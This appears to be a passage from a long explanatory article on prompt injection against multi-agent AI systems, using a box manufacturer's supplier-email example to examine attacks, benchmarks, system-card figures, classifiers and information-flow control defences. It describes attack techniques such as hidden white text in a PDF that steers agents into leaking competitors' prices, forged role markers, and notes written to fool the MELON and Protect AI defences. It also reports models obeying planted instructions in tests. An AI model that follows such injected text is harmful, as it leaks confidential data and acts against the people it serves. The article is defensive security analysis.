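Agent discovery also saved the attacker work. Costello's text did not have to name an agent, because the product searched for a suitable one. In the Unit 42 attack on Amazon's Bedrock, by contrast, the researchers had to find out which agents existed before they could direct a message to one.

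ServiceNow told Costello that this behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. Costello also described it to The Hacker News (2025) as "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". So customers must again fix it themselves. Costello says the attacks worked only when tools could run without approval. AppOmni recommends that a person approve each use of a powerful tool, such as one that changes records or sends email. It also recommends dividing agents into teams that each have only the tools for one task.

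AppOmni (2025) also announced a product that monitors Now Assist for such attacks, so it had a reason to emphasize the danger. Its advice on settings is free to follow, but separating agents has limits. The box manufacturer could put its intake agent and records agent in different teams, so that an instruction in an email could no longer bring in the records agent directly. But the supplier's legitimate question about its contract also has to get from the intake agent to the records agent, so some component must still connect the teams and decide which requests to pass on.

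### The "protocol pivot" and the flaws behind it

In October 2026, news sites reported a series of findings by independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin involving organisations including Google and JPMorgan Chase. In most cases, the published details show a more ordinary problem than the one described in the French article *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, which says that in every case an attacker could make an agent pass malicious instructions to other agents.

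Mohiuddin uses the term "protocol pivoting" for an attack that enters through one protocol and continues through another. He defined the term in June, writing as Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. The attack starts when an agent reads an injected instruction that makes it use an MCP tool on an internal service. The agent then delegates a task through A2A to a second agent, which inherits the first agent's trust. Finally, the second agent negotiates with an outside service in the first agent's name.

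That sequence is prompt injection, as Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec argues in the Russian article *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026). But the June document presents it as a subject for further analysis and reports no test of it. Mohiuddin had tested his automated scanner only on servers built to contain known flaws, and he made no claim about systems in use.

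Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that the organisations fixed a server-side request forgery flaw. In this older kind of flaw, an outsider gets a server to send a request to an address the outsider chooses. Because the server is inside the company's network, it may be able to reach systems that the outsider cannot.

Suppose the box manufacturer has an MCP server that downloads product specifications from suppliers' websites. An agent gives the server a web address, and the server returns the page. If the server does not check the address, someone could supply the address of an internal payroll system, and the server would fetch the page from there. Checking only the name in the address is not enough, because an attacker can make the name lead to a harmless public machine during the check and to an internal one a moment later, a trick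 called DNS rebinding. A permitted page can also redirect the server to a forbidden one. The June document therefore requires servers to check the actual destination when they connect, and again after each redirect.

Google's flaw is the best documented. Its MCP Toolbox for Databases did not restrict redirects or check the IP addresses it connected to, so a crafted value in a tool call could make it send requests to internal systems. Google's public advisory lists the flaw as CVE-2026-14540, with a severity score of 8.0, and credits Mohiuddin. The fix added lists of permitted and blocked addresses and a defence against DNS rebinding.

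JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documentation. One checked addresses against a list of approved sites, and the other fetched any address it received. Weaviate, a database company, limited a setting in its software to Google's own addresses. Both accounts come from Mohiuddin himself. He also reported flaws of the same type at France's digital directorate and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia, which have since been fixed. He says five US federal servers have unresolved findings. In September, Rapid7, a security company, fixed a flaw with a severity score of only 2.7.

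Whether this type of flaw counts as injection depends on which part of the attack you look at. The missing address check is an ordinary programming error, and anyone able to call the tool directly could exploit it without a language model. Injection gives an outsider another way to exploit it, because a model given hostile text may write the attacker's address into a tool call. The June document therefore tells server developers to treat every value in a tool call as untrusted.

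Checking the destination works even if the attacker fully controls the model. Google's fix closes this route for any caller, but it does not make an agent less likely to follow instructions in a document or determine when a second agent should accept work from the first.

### How often do attackers try this?

Searching the public web for planted instructions gives some indication of how often real attackers attempt injection, which demonstrations do not measure. In 2026, Google published a study that looked for such instructions in Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of the English-speaking web, each containing 2 to 3 billion pages.

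Most text that looks like an injection is harmless, because security articles and research papers quote examples. Google therefore filtered the pages in three stages. Software first searched for common phrases, such as requests to ignore instructions or sentences addressed to any AI reading the page. Google then used its Gemini model to assess the intent of each passage and whether it belonged to the surrounding text. Finally, people reviewed the results.

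Many of the injections that remained were pranks, such as hidden text asking an assistant to change its tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include extra context, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business over competitors. Many sites had text telling AI agents not to crawl them, and one had text meant to lure agents to a page that never finished loading. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and these were crude. Several pages contained commands to delete all the files on a user's machine, but Google thought the commands were unlikely to work.

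Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It didn't give the number of pages for either month, so the increase could have been from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200, which would pose very different risks to a company whose agents browse the web. Three months is also a short period from which to infer a lasting trend, although Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

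The study counted text on pages, so it cannot show how many agents read that text, obeyed it or caused any damage. The archive leaves out most social media and any site that requires a login or refuses crawlers. The search could also miss unusual wording, which a capable attacker has good reason to use. Public pages also reveal little about attacks sent by email. An attacker who wants a manufacturer's box prices would email the manufacturer rather than post instructions on a website and wait for its agent to visit.

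The security company Forcepoint also searched live pages for injections. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. However, Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools rather than isolated experiments. That is plausible, but people also copy published examples, so shared templates alone do not show that the sites had a common operator.

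Confirmed cases of harm are harder to find than attempts. Invariant Labs took data from an account it had set up for the purpose, and Costello planted the malicious ticket himself. The October 2026 reports about Mohiuddin's work describe flaws that a researcher found and organisations repaired, but they don't identify a theft.

There are few confirmed thefts, perhaps partly because thefts are hard to notice. Infobae, in its account of Mohiuddin's findings, explains that each agent in a chain may be doing exactly what its designers intended, so there may be no obvious sign of an attack. If the white text in the supplier's PDF worked, the manufacturer's logs would show a permitted database query followed by an email to a known supplier. To recognise the theft, someone would have to read the email and know that the prices in it came from other suppliers' contracts.

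## Can models or filters recognise an injected instruction?

The manufacturer could keep its four agents as they are and rely on them to ignore the white text in the supplier's PDF. The model's developer can train it to give a supplier's words little authority. The harness can label those words with their source, and a separate classifier can look for attacks. These defences fit into existing systems, but they rely on a model judging text correctly.

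### Training a model to rank instructions by source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares language models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposes training the model to follow the instruction from the higher-ranked source when two instructions conflict, with tool output ranked lowest.

Developers first produce many conversations in which a low-ranked passage contradicts a higher-ranked one. For each, they supply a response that obeys the higher-ranked source and adjust the model until it tends to respond that way. They can then give it new conflicts and reward the responses that people prefer. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the 2024 version had three ranks and used GPT-3.5. The newer paper uses five ranks instead and treats a violation as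 more serious if it overrides a higher rank.

In the boxes example, a suitable training conversation would include the company's instruction to summarize quotations, followed by a PDF with a request for competitors' prices. The desired response would summarize the quotation and ignore the request.

The ranking works only if the harness gives each passage the right role. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that developers have trained models to give more influence to anything with a privileged label, so a wrong label helps the attacker. The ChatInject attack forges the markers that separate roles so that tool output appears to come from a more trusted source.

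Agents can cause the same error without any forgery. Suppose the intake agent's summary includes the supplier's request for competitors' prices, and the orchestrator's harness inserts that summary as a user message. The request then has the same priority as an employee's, so the model may do what the supplier wants even if it follows its training perfectly.

### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting changes untrusted text so that the model can more easily tell where it came from. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes three ways to do this:

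- Delimiting puts special markers before and after the text.
- Marking inserts a special character throughout it, for example between every two words.
- Encoding rewrites the whole text in another form, such as Base64, which the model must decode as it reads.

The harness also tells the model what the marks mean and not to follow instructions in the marked text. An attacker who guesses a delimiter can write a false end marker and put instructions after it, so that they appear to be outside the marked text. Encoding makes this harder because the harness encodes the attacker's marker with the rest of the text, but a weaker model may make mistakes decoding it.

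The 2024 paper found that spotlighting significantly reduced the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Microsoft combines spotlighting with hardened system prompts and the Prompt Shields product, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

The manufacturer would add the marks in the intake agent's harness, after extracting the PDF's text and before sending it to the model. But the model then writes a summary in unmarked prose, so the orchestrator's harness would have to add marks to the summary. It can do that only if it has a record that an outsider's text went into the summary.

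### Screening text with a classifier

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, here "safe" and "injection". The harness sends it a passage and receives a score. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the harness blocks the passage or holds it for a person to review.

The manufacturer could put a classifier in several places. If it screened incoming messages, it would check the email and the PDF, which still contain the attacker's original wording. Between the intake agent and the orchestrator, it would check the summary, but a list of three things the supplier would like to know may not look like an attack. It could also check each tool call before the harness runs it, as *StepGuard* (2026) does with its guard model. The classifier's input would then include the prices in the reply to the supplier, but not where they came from.

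A false positive is a legitimate passage that the classifier flags. Suppose the company receives 10,000 emails, of which ten contain attacks, and the classifier catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag nine attacks and about 100 legitimate emails, so staff who check the flagged emails will find an attack in only about one in twelve. A higher threshold would reduce their work but let more attacks through.

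Honest suppliers also write instructions, such as requests to quote a reference number or send a signed copy to a new address. An agent that ignored all of them would be of little use, so AgentDyn, one of the benchmarks used in StepGuard, includes helpful instructions from third parties.

### How AgentDojo tests a defence

A defence can achieve a perfect security score by blocking everything, so researchers also need to measure whether the agent still does its job. AgentDojo is a widely used benchmark that measures both. It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email and files, a bank, a travel-booking service and Slack. The original version, described in *AgentDojo* (2024), had 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases.

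Each security test pairs a user's task with an attacker's. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a user who wants unread emails summarized and forwarded to a team leader, and an attacker who wants calendar events sent to an outside server. The benchmark places the attacker's text where untrusted content would normally appear, such as the body of an email. When the agent has finished, ordinary code checks whether it took actions such as sending an email or moving money, so the result doesn't depend on another model's grading. Researchers report the attack success rate alongside utility, the share of users' tasks that the agent completed.

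AgentDojo acknowledges that its attacks are relatively simple. A defence that stops all of them may still fail against an attacker who has studied the defence.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

A test with fixed attacks uses the same texts against every defence, while an adaptive attack is designed or adjusted for the one being tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero.

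Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed texts, scored the results and used the best ones to improve the next proposals. One method used gradients, calculations from inside the model that indicate which changes to the text will help. Another trained a language model to write attacks, rewarding it when they succeeded. A third was an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly altered the most promising texts. The team also held an online competition with more than 500 people.

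| Defence | How it works | Result of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text to show its source | Over 95% success |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised prompt against harmful requests | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against harmful requests | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | Succeeded in every case tested |
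| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injection in agent tasks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a different task and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

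RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful answers for themselves. The rates come from different tests, so they do not show which defence is best. Comparing fixed and adaptive attacks is more informative. MetaSecAlign allowed only 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks to succeed, but 96% of the adaptive ones.

An attacker defeated MELON by exploiting its design. MELON runs the model a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the tool output. If the model makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from an injection. The attacker added a note telling any system that was only summarising the file to ignore the instructions. The model then didn't make the injected call in the second run, so MELON had no match to detect.

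A simpler attack fooled the Protect AI classifier with a note claiming that, under company policy, anyone who rescheduled a meeting must log the change by deleting a certain file. Nothing in the wording is suspicious, so recognising the attack requires knowing that the company has no such policy. A supplier could just as easily write that quotations must include current market prices for comparison. Even a better classifier cannot identify such attacks from the text alone, because the same sentence might be legitimate at another company.

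The attackers had advantages that a supplier would lack. In the tests of classifiers, the automated search received the classifier's score after each attempt. The team also assumed ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, however much computing that took. Human participants had limited information and feedback but still succeeded in every case tested. On a selected subset of scenarios, they collectively succeeded in 100%, compared with 69% for the automated search.

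Combining several classifiers did not stop the attacks either. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers, who wrote most of the injections that Google found on public web pages.

### The figures in the 2026 system cards

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic and OpenAI publish results from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in which people attack AI systems. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one such contest in a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes.

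The Anthropic figures below are from the Claude Opus 5 card, as quoted in Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The other figures are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, reported by Anthropic | Up to 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, reported by Anthropic | 1 | 3.1% |
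| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, reported by Anthropic | Up to 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, reported by OpenAI | Up to 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, reported by OpenAI | Up to 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own indirect attacks | Average per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own indirect attacks | Average per query | 3.77% |

Readers can compare models within one developer's Gray Swan results, but not across the two cards. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in one and 27.0% in the other, so the tests must have differed. OpenAI used 1,810 selected attacks from contests in early 2026, covering coding, computer use and other tools. It tested Astra with safeguards on, so Astra's 8.5% may reflect filters as well as the model. The attacks also came from a fixed collection, so even the results for 15 attempts do not show how well someone could do by tailoring attacks to Astra.

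Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's and Astra's was just under a third, but this is only weak evidence that Opus 5 is more resistant than Astra, because different attacks can reverse a ranking. In OpenAI's own tests, attacks on the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 2.94% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Attacks on Sol succeeded slightly more often. On Anthropic's Gray Swan figures, Luna was much worse, at 43.9% against Sol's 20.0%.

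Resistance also depends on the task. VentureBeat reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Neither result applies directly to the manufacturer's agents, which read email and query databases.

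Opus 5 did better in a browser, where The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios are treated as independent trials, that result is still consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic announced two later models in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

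Google offers no comparable number. VentureBeat found no published injection test for Gemini 3.x in its June comparison of developers' safety documents. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

In one of OpenAI's tests of messages between agents, an agent with a browsing task could find a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra never followed them, although it interacted with the board in 27% of runs. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so Sol's rate does not predict how often it would follow such instructions in ordinary use.

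### The case for relying on the model

Training protects every agent that uses the model, including those whose owners know nothing about prompt injection. The manufacturer would get this protection by switching to a newer model, without writing new rules or blocking legitimate tasks with a crude restriction. A well-trained model can also stop an attack at the first hop, before the instruction gets into a summary.

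Models are rapidly getting better at resisting injected instructions. On Gray Swan's test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. OpenAI now trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. This may avoid a weakness that Nasr and colleagues found in earlier defences, which had been trained on fixed or weak attacks. In image recognition, adversarial training gave meaningful protection only when it searched for new attacks during training. Willison, long a sceptic, wrote in June 2026 that developers' training appears to make these attacks much harder.

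He still advised against using a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage. After 6,000 attempts failed in one case, he noted that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

### Why 1% can be too high

Suppose each malicious email has a 1% chance of making the manufacturer's agents disclose a competitor's prices. Assume also that the attempts are independent, that the chance stays the same, and that nobody notices and blocks the sender. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

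1 − 0.99ⁿ

That gives 9.6% for ten emails, 50% for 69 and 63% for 100. Sending 100 emails costs almost nothing, and an attacker can use many addresses.

Assuming that attempts are independent usually overstates the effect of repetition, because some situations in the test resist every attack while others give way quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates against that model of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for 100. But an attacker who learns from each reply could do better than independence predicts, since the chance of success would rise with each attempt.

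If 1,000 malicious emails arrive in a year and each has a 1% chance of success, the company should expect ten successful attacks on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. Whether that is acceptable depends on what each attack can do. Staff can correct a badly worded summary, but they cannot recall a competitor's prices once the correspondence agent has sent them. The company therefore needs a rule outside the model that blocks the email even when the model follows an injected instruction.

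## How can data be classified so that a rule can stop a harmful flow?

A rule outside the model can block the harmful email only if it can distinguish that email from a polite reply to the same supplier. The wording is a poor guide because an attacker can vary it endlessly. The simplest rules are instead based on what an agent is able to do. More precise rules are based on where each piece of data came from and who may receive it.

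### Two rules about what an agent can do

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) advises users never to combine three capabilities in an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and external communication. Removing any one prevents an attacker from using the agent to steal data. External communication is hard to remove completely, because an agent can leak data even by loading an image or showing the user a link.

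The manufacturer's agents need all three between them to answer suppliers, so avoiding the combination altogether would mean giving up the task.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and makes room for supervised agents. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent must have no more than two of these properties within a session:

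- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for example by deleting a file or paying an invoice. If an agent needs all three properties in one session, a person or some other reliable check must supervise it.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes [A], or work without sensitive data, which removes [B]. It could also write only to trusted recipients, or send a message only after a person has checked the draft, which restricts [C]. Most of these options don't suit the manufacturer, because its agents are meant to read outsiders' mail and answer from company records. Limiting the recipients doesn't help when the company intends to reply to the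 supplier who planted the white text. The remaining option is for a member of staff to approve every reply.

The rule is also easy to misapply when a system has several agents. The intake agent has only [A], the records agent only [B] and the correspondence agent only [C], so checking each agent separately would approve the system that the white text exploits. Meta advises developers to focus on preventing an attack from completing the path from [A] through [B] to [C]. The manufacturer should therefore apply the rule to its agents as a group. Starting a new session helps only if no untrusted content carries over, and a summary of the old session could contain the supplier's request.

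Even two properties can be enough to cause harm. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule because it covers damage as well as theft, but objected to Meta's description of [A] and [C] together as "safe". Suppose an agent can read and accept quotations but has no access to private data. White text could make it accept a quotation at double the usual price. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes any sensitive system, so an agent without [B] can change only unimportant things, such as files in a sealed-off test environment. On that reading, the ordering system falls under [B], and the agent has all three properties. Meta also changed "safe" to "lower risk". The rule holds on Ayzenberg's reading, but most of the effort in applying it then goes into deciding correctly which of the company's systems are sensitive.

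The other pairs carry risks too. An agent with [A] and [B] that reports only to a buyer could wrongly tell the buyer that the supplier's quotation is the cheapest. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent this kind of misinformation. An agent with [B] and [C] can send the wrong file even if it reads no text from outsiders.

The rule is also stricter than it needs to be. Because it is based on everything the agent could send, a person would have to approve even a reply that tells the supplier when its own contract ends. A rule based on the data in the actual reply could let it through.

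### Why "confidential" is not enough

Many companies already mark documents as public, internal or confidential. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) describes the general form of such a scale. If the levels are numbered from least to most sensitive, data may move from level *i* to level *j* only if *i* ≤ *j*. Anything made from data at two levels takes the higher level, so an internal memo that quotes a confidential contract becomes confidential.

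A single scale cannot express which confidential data each supplier may see. For example, the manufacturer has confidential contracts with Alder, the supplier that sent the PDF, and with Birch, one of Alder's competitors. Alder may see its own contract but not Birch's.

The scale also does not record whether data may influence an action. Alder's quotation is confidential because the company would not want Birch to see it, but an outsider wrote it. The company's purchasing terms are public, but its agents should follow them. An agent that gave more weight to more confidential text would trust the quotation over the terms. Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* separates the two concerns with the example of a payroll system, where confidentiality prevents employees from finding out the boss's salary and integrity prevents them from changing their own.

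Confidentiality and integrity need separate sets of levels. Sandhu points out that if a single label is used for both, the two sets of rules conflict, and a program can read or write only data with exactly the same label as its own. No data could then move from one level to another.

Ordinary access permissions also don't control what happens to copied data, which Sandhu illustrates with three users. Tom lets Dick, but not Harry, read a private file. Dick uses a text editor that Harry wrote, and the editor secretly copies the file into a new one that Harry may open. No step breaks the permissions, because they apply only to the original file. Similarly, the manufacturer's contracts database can check whether the records agent may read Birch's contract, but once the price is in a message to the orchestrator, the database can't control who sees it.

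### The two labels and their rules

Information-flow control (IFC) labels data, carries the labels to everything derived from it, and checks them before the harness releases data or takes an action. A confidentiality label records who may receive the data, and an integrity label records how far the data's source may influence actions.

The theory of using labels to control data flow dates from the 1970s, when much of the demand came from the American military. Bell and LaPadula wrote rules for confidentiality, Biba proposed similar ones for integrity, and Denning described the mathematical structure behind such rules. To check a flow, a system needs an order on labels, a way to combine them, and conditions for reading and writing.

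**The order.** Write A → B if data with label A may flow to a place with label B. If confidentiality labels are lists of readers, the condition is:

R₁ → R₂ only if R₂ ⊆ R₁

To protect confidentiality, data may flow only to a destination where everyone who can read it is already on the data's reader list. To protect integrity, untrusted data may not flow to a place that others rely on as trusted, though trusted data may flow to a place that holds untrusted data. For example, an agent may quote the company's purchasing policy in its notes on Alder's PDF, but it may not copy text from the PDF into the policy.

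In Denning's ordering, if data may flow from class A to class B and from B to C, it must also be allowed to flow from A to C. Otherwise an agent could get around a ban on direct transfers from A to C by sending the data through B.

**Combining labels.** Anything derived from several sources takes the least restrictive label to which all of them may flow. This label is called the least upper bound, or join, of the sources' labels. When labels are lists of permitted readers, the join is the intersection of those lists.

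Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer his unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales, and another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but may not see them yet. Once the agent has read both, the label on anything it writes is:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore cannot send its answer to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the reader lists for both the email and the answer would have included him.

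For integrity, one untrusted source is enough to make the result untrusted. If each label is a pair, with a reader list R and an integrity level *i*, the join (written ⊕) is:

(R₁, *i*₁) ⊕ (R₂, *i*₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, the lower of *i*₁ and *i*₂)

**Reading and writing.** An agent also has a label, P. It may read data labelled A only if A → P, and it may write to a place labelled B only if P → B. Together, these conditions give A → P → B, and so A → B. Whatever the agent does with the data, its output can go only where the data itself could have gone.

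Sandhu explains that if nobody knows what a program does with its inputs, the safe assumption is that everything it reads may affect everything it writes. The method suits language models because its rule does not require anyone to trace which sentence in a model's input led to which sentence in its answer, which nobody can do reliably.

In the usual formulation, with higher levels for more secret or more trustworthy data, the conditions are:

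| | Confidentiality (Bell and LaPadula) | Integrity (Biba) |
|---|---|---|
| A program may read data only if | its own level is at least as high as the data's | the data's level is at least as high as its own |
| A program may write to a place only if | the place's level is at least as high as its own | its own level is at least as high as the place's |

The confidentiality rule for writing forbids a program working with secrets from writing to a public file, even if the output is harmless. Bell and LaPadula's model exempts people from this rule. It assumes that someone cleared for secrets can write a public document without leaking any, whereas a program may contain hidden code that copies them. An agent that has read a stranger's PDF should be restricted like a program, because the PDF may contain hidden instructions to leak secrets.

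On its own, though, that rule would let a program with no clearance overwrite a secret file, since the data flows only upwards. Biba's rules can prevent this. Sandhu shows that combining them with the first rule is equivalent to using a single order on pairs of labels, so one comparison checks both.

Denning distinguishes between a place whose label stays constant and one whose label depends on its contents. Alder's mailbox has a fixed label, because Alder reads whatever arrives there. A changing label suits an agent's conversation better. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines the conversation's label as the join of the labels on all the messages sent to the model. The agent can then read widely, but each restricted item it reads narrows the list of people it may write to.

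### The label of a reply to Alder

Suppose the correspondence agent drafts a reply that thanks Alder for its quotation, confirms that the contract ends in December and states that the company paid the March invoice on 12 April. The draft uses three sources:

| Source | May be read by | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's PDF | Alder, purchasing, finance | Untrusted |
| Alder's contract | Alder, purchasing, finance | Trusted |
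| Ledger | Purchasing, finance | Trusted |

Alder's lawyers may have written parts of the contract, but the company treats it as trusted because staff reviewed it before signing. The records agent's query returns only the payment date from the ledger, without the description field, which might contain text written by a supplier.

The reader list for the draft is:

{Alder, purchasing, finance} ∩ {Alder, purchasing, finance} ∩ {purchasing, finance} = {purchasing, finance}

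Its integrity label is "untrusted" because the PDF is untrusted. Suppose the finance department also runs a payment agent that can change suppliers' bank details and accepts only trusted data.

| Destination | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | Block, or refer to a person | Alder is not on the reader list |
| Finance staff | Allow | Finance is on the list, and staff may read untrusted text |
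| Orchestrator | Allow | It works for purchasing, accepts untrusted data and takes on the draft's label |
| Payment agent | Block | Finance may read the draft, but this agent accepts only trusted data |

An agent run by another firm counts as that firm. If Alder replaced its mailbox with an A2A agent, the decision would not change.

The company needs both labels because a rule that checked only confidentiality would allow the draft to reach the payment agent, along with any instruction in the PDF to pay Alder's next invoice into a new bank account.

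The decision about Alder is a mistake, however, because nothing in the draft is secret from Alder. The cause is the single label on the entire ledger. The company can instead label each entry, so that the supplier named on an invoice may read its payment date. The calculation becomes:

{Alder, purchasing, finance} ∩ {Alder, purchasing, finance} ∩ {Alder, purchasing, finance} = {Alder, purchasing, finance}

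The reply can now go to Alder, provided that the manufacturer also permits emails whose text depends on untrusted data. Microsoft describes one possible policy, under which untrusted data can never influence a consequential action. If every email counted as consequential, that policy would stop the agents from answering suppliers, since every answer depends on what the supplier wrote. The manufacturer could allow such emails when every recipient is on the reader list, and reserve the stricter policy for payments and orders.

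Next, suppose that the white text works and the records agent fetches Birch's contract. The labels on the other sources still allow Alder to read them, but the reader list for the new draft is:

{Alder, purchasing, finance} ∩ {Birch, purchasing, finance} = {purchasing, finance}

The harness blocks the email no matter how many agents have reworded the request. It also does so if the draft leaves out Birch's price and only mentions that Alder's quotation is 8% too high. If the white text also includes a new address for the reply, the harness has to identify its owner, and an unknown address matches nobody on the list.

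This protection can also block harmless messages. For example, if a buyer had asked the correspondence agent earlier in the same conversation to compare the two contracts, the harness would block a reply about the March invoice, because it cannot detect whether the model ignored Birch's figures. As conversations grow and agents share more data, this can lead to label creep, in which restrictive labels spread through a system until they block useful actions.

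### Making exceptions on purpose

Declassification is a deliberate decision to let data reach people its confidentiality label excludes. For example, a buyer may decide to tell Alder that another supplier charges 40 cents a box, to try to get a better price. That figure comes from Birch's contract, so no ordinary calculation will add Alder to the figure's reader list.

An attacker may be able to trigger a decision to release data. Robust declassification prevents untrusted content from doing this. Microsoft's example is a policy for posting messages to a Teams channel. The policy allows the post if everything that has influenced the agent is trusted. Otherwise, it checks whether every channel member is on the message's reader list. If they all are, it allows the post. If not, it requires a person's approval and shows that person which members would gain access.

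Under a similar policy for email, the buyer could have an agent send the 40-cent figure to Alder from a conversation that contains only company data. If Alder's PDF were in the conversation, the harness would hold the email until someone approved it. The approval request should show the figure, its source and the proposed recipient, so that the person approving it understands what they are releasing.

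The policy protects against injection more than against error. In a fully trusted conversation, it would let an agent post Birch's price to the wrong channel by mistake. A company more worried about accidents could check the reader list every time and require a person's approval for any exception.

Robust declassification is also a reason to label each ledger entry separately instead of releasing payment dates on request. If the whole ledger had one restrictive label, each answer about an invoice would need a declassification triggered by the supplier's own email, so the harness would have to refer every such question to a person. With separate labels, staff have already decided who may see each payment date when an email arrives, so an attacker's text cannot affect that decision.

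The equivalent exception for integrity is endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat untrusted data as trusted. The manufacturer needs endorsement whenever it accepts a quotation, because the price came from an outsider. GitHub's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a version for open-source projects. A maintainer who has checked an outsider's issue can raise its integrity by adding a chosen tag or a thumbs-up, but a thumbs-down from another qualified maintainer takes precedence.

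People can endorse only what they have seen. A buyer who opened Alder's PDF, found the quotation reasonable and approved the whole file would also approve the white text. It is safer for the buyer to endorse specific values, such as a price of 42 cents and delivery on 1 February. The harness could then mark those two values as trusted and keep the PDF untrusted. The same caution applies to the signed contract, because the lawyers who reviewed its terms may not have looked for hidden instructions to an agent.

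Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents in which endorsement is an explicit command, so a reviewer can find each place where a program uses it. They also prove that changing an integrity label by endorsement preserves the confidentiality guarantee. For example, endorsing Alder's price does not add Alder to the reader list of Birch's contract. But some policies, including Microsoft's, make release depend on integrity. Under such a policy, a careless endorsement could make a conversation appear fully trusted and so permit a declassification.

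### What the guarantee assumes

These rules aim for a property called noninterference. Suppose the manufacturer's system ran twice with the same emails and records, except that Birch's price was 38 cents in one run and 45 cents in the other. If nothing is declassified, Alder should be unable to tell the runs apart. Likewise, changing only the untrusted text should not change any result that the system labels as trusted.

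Garby and colleagues prove a version of this for every program in their language, including programs in which the model writes code that the harness then runs. Because a model can answer the same input differently each time, their proof compares the probabilities of different outcomes. As is common in this field, the proof allows secret data to affect whether a program finishes, so Alder might learn something from getting no reply.

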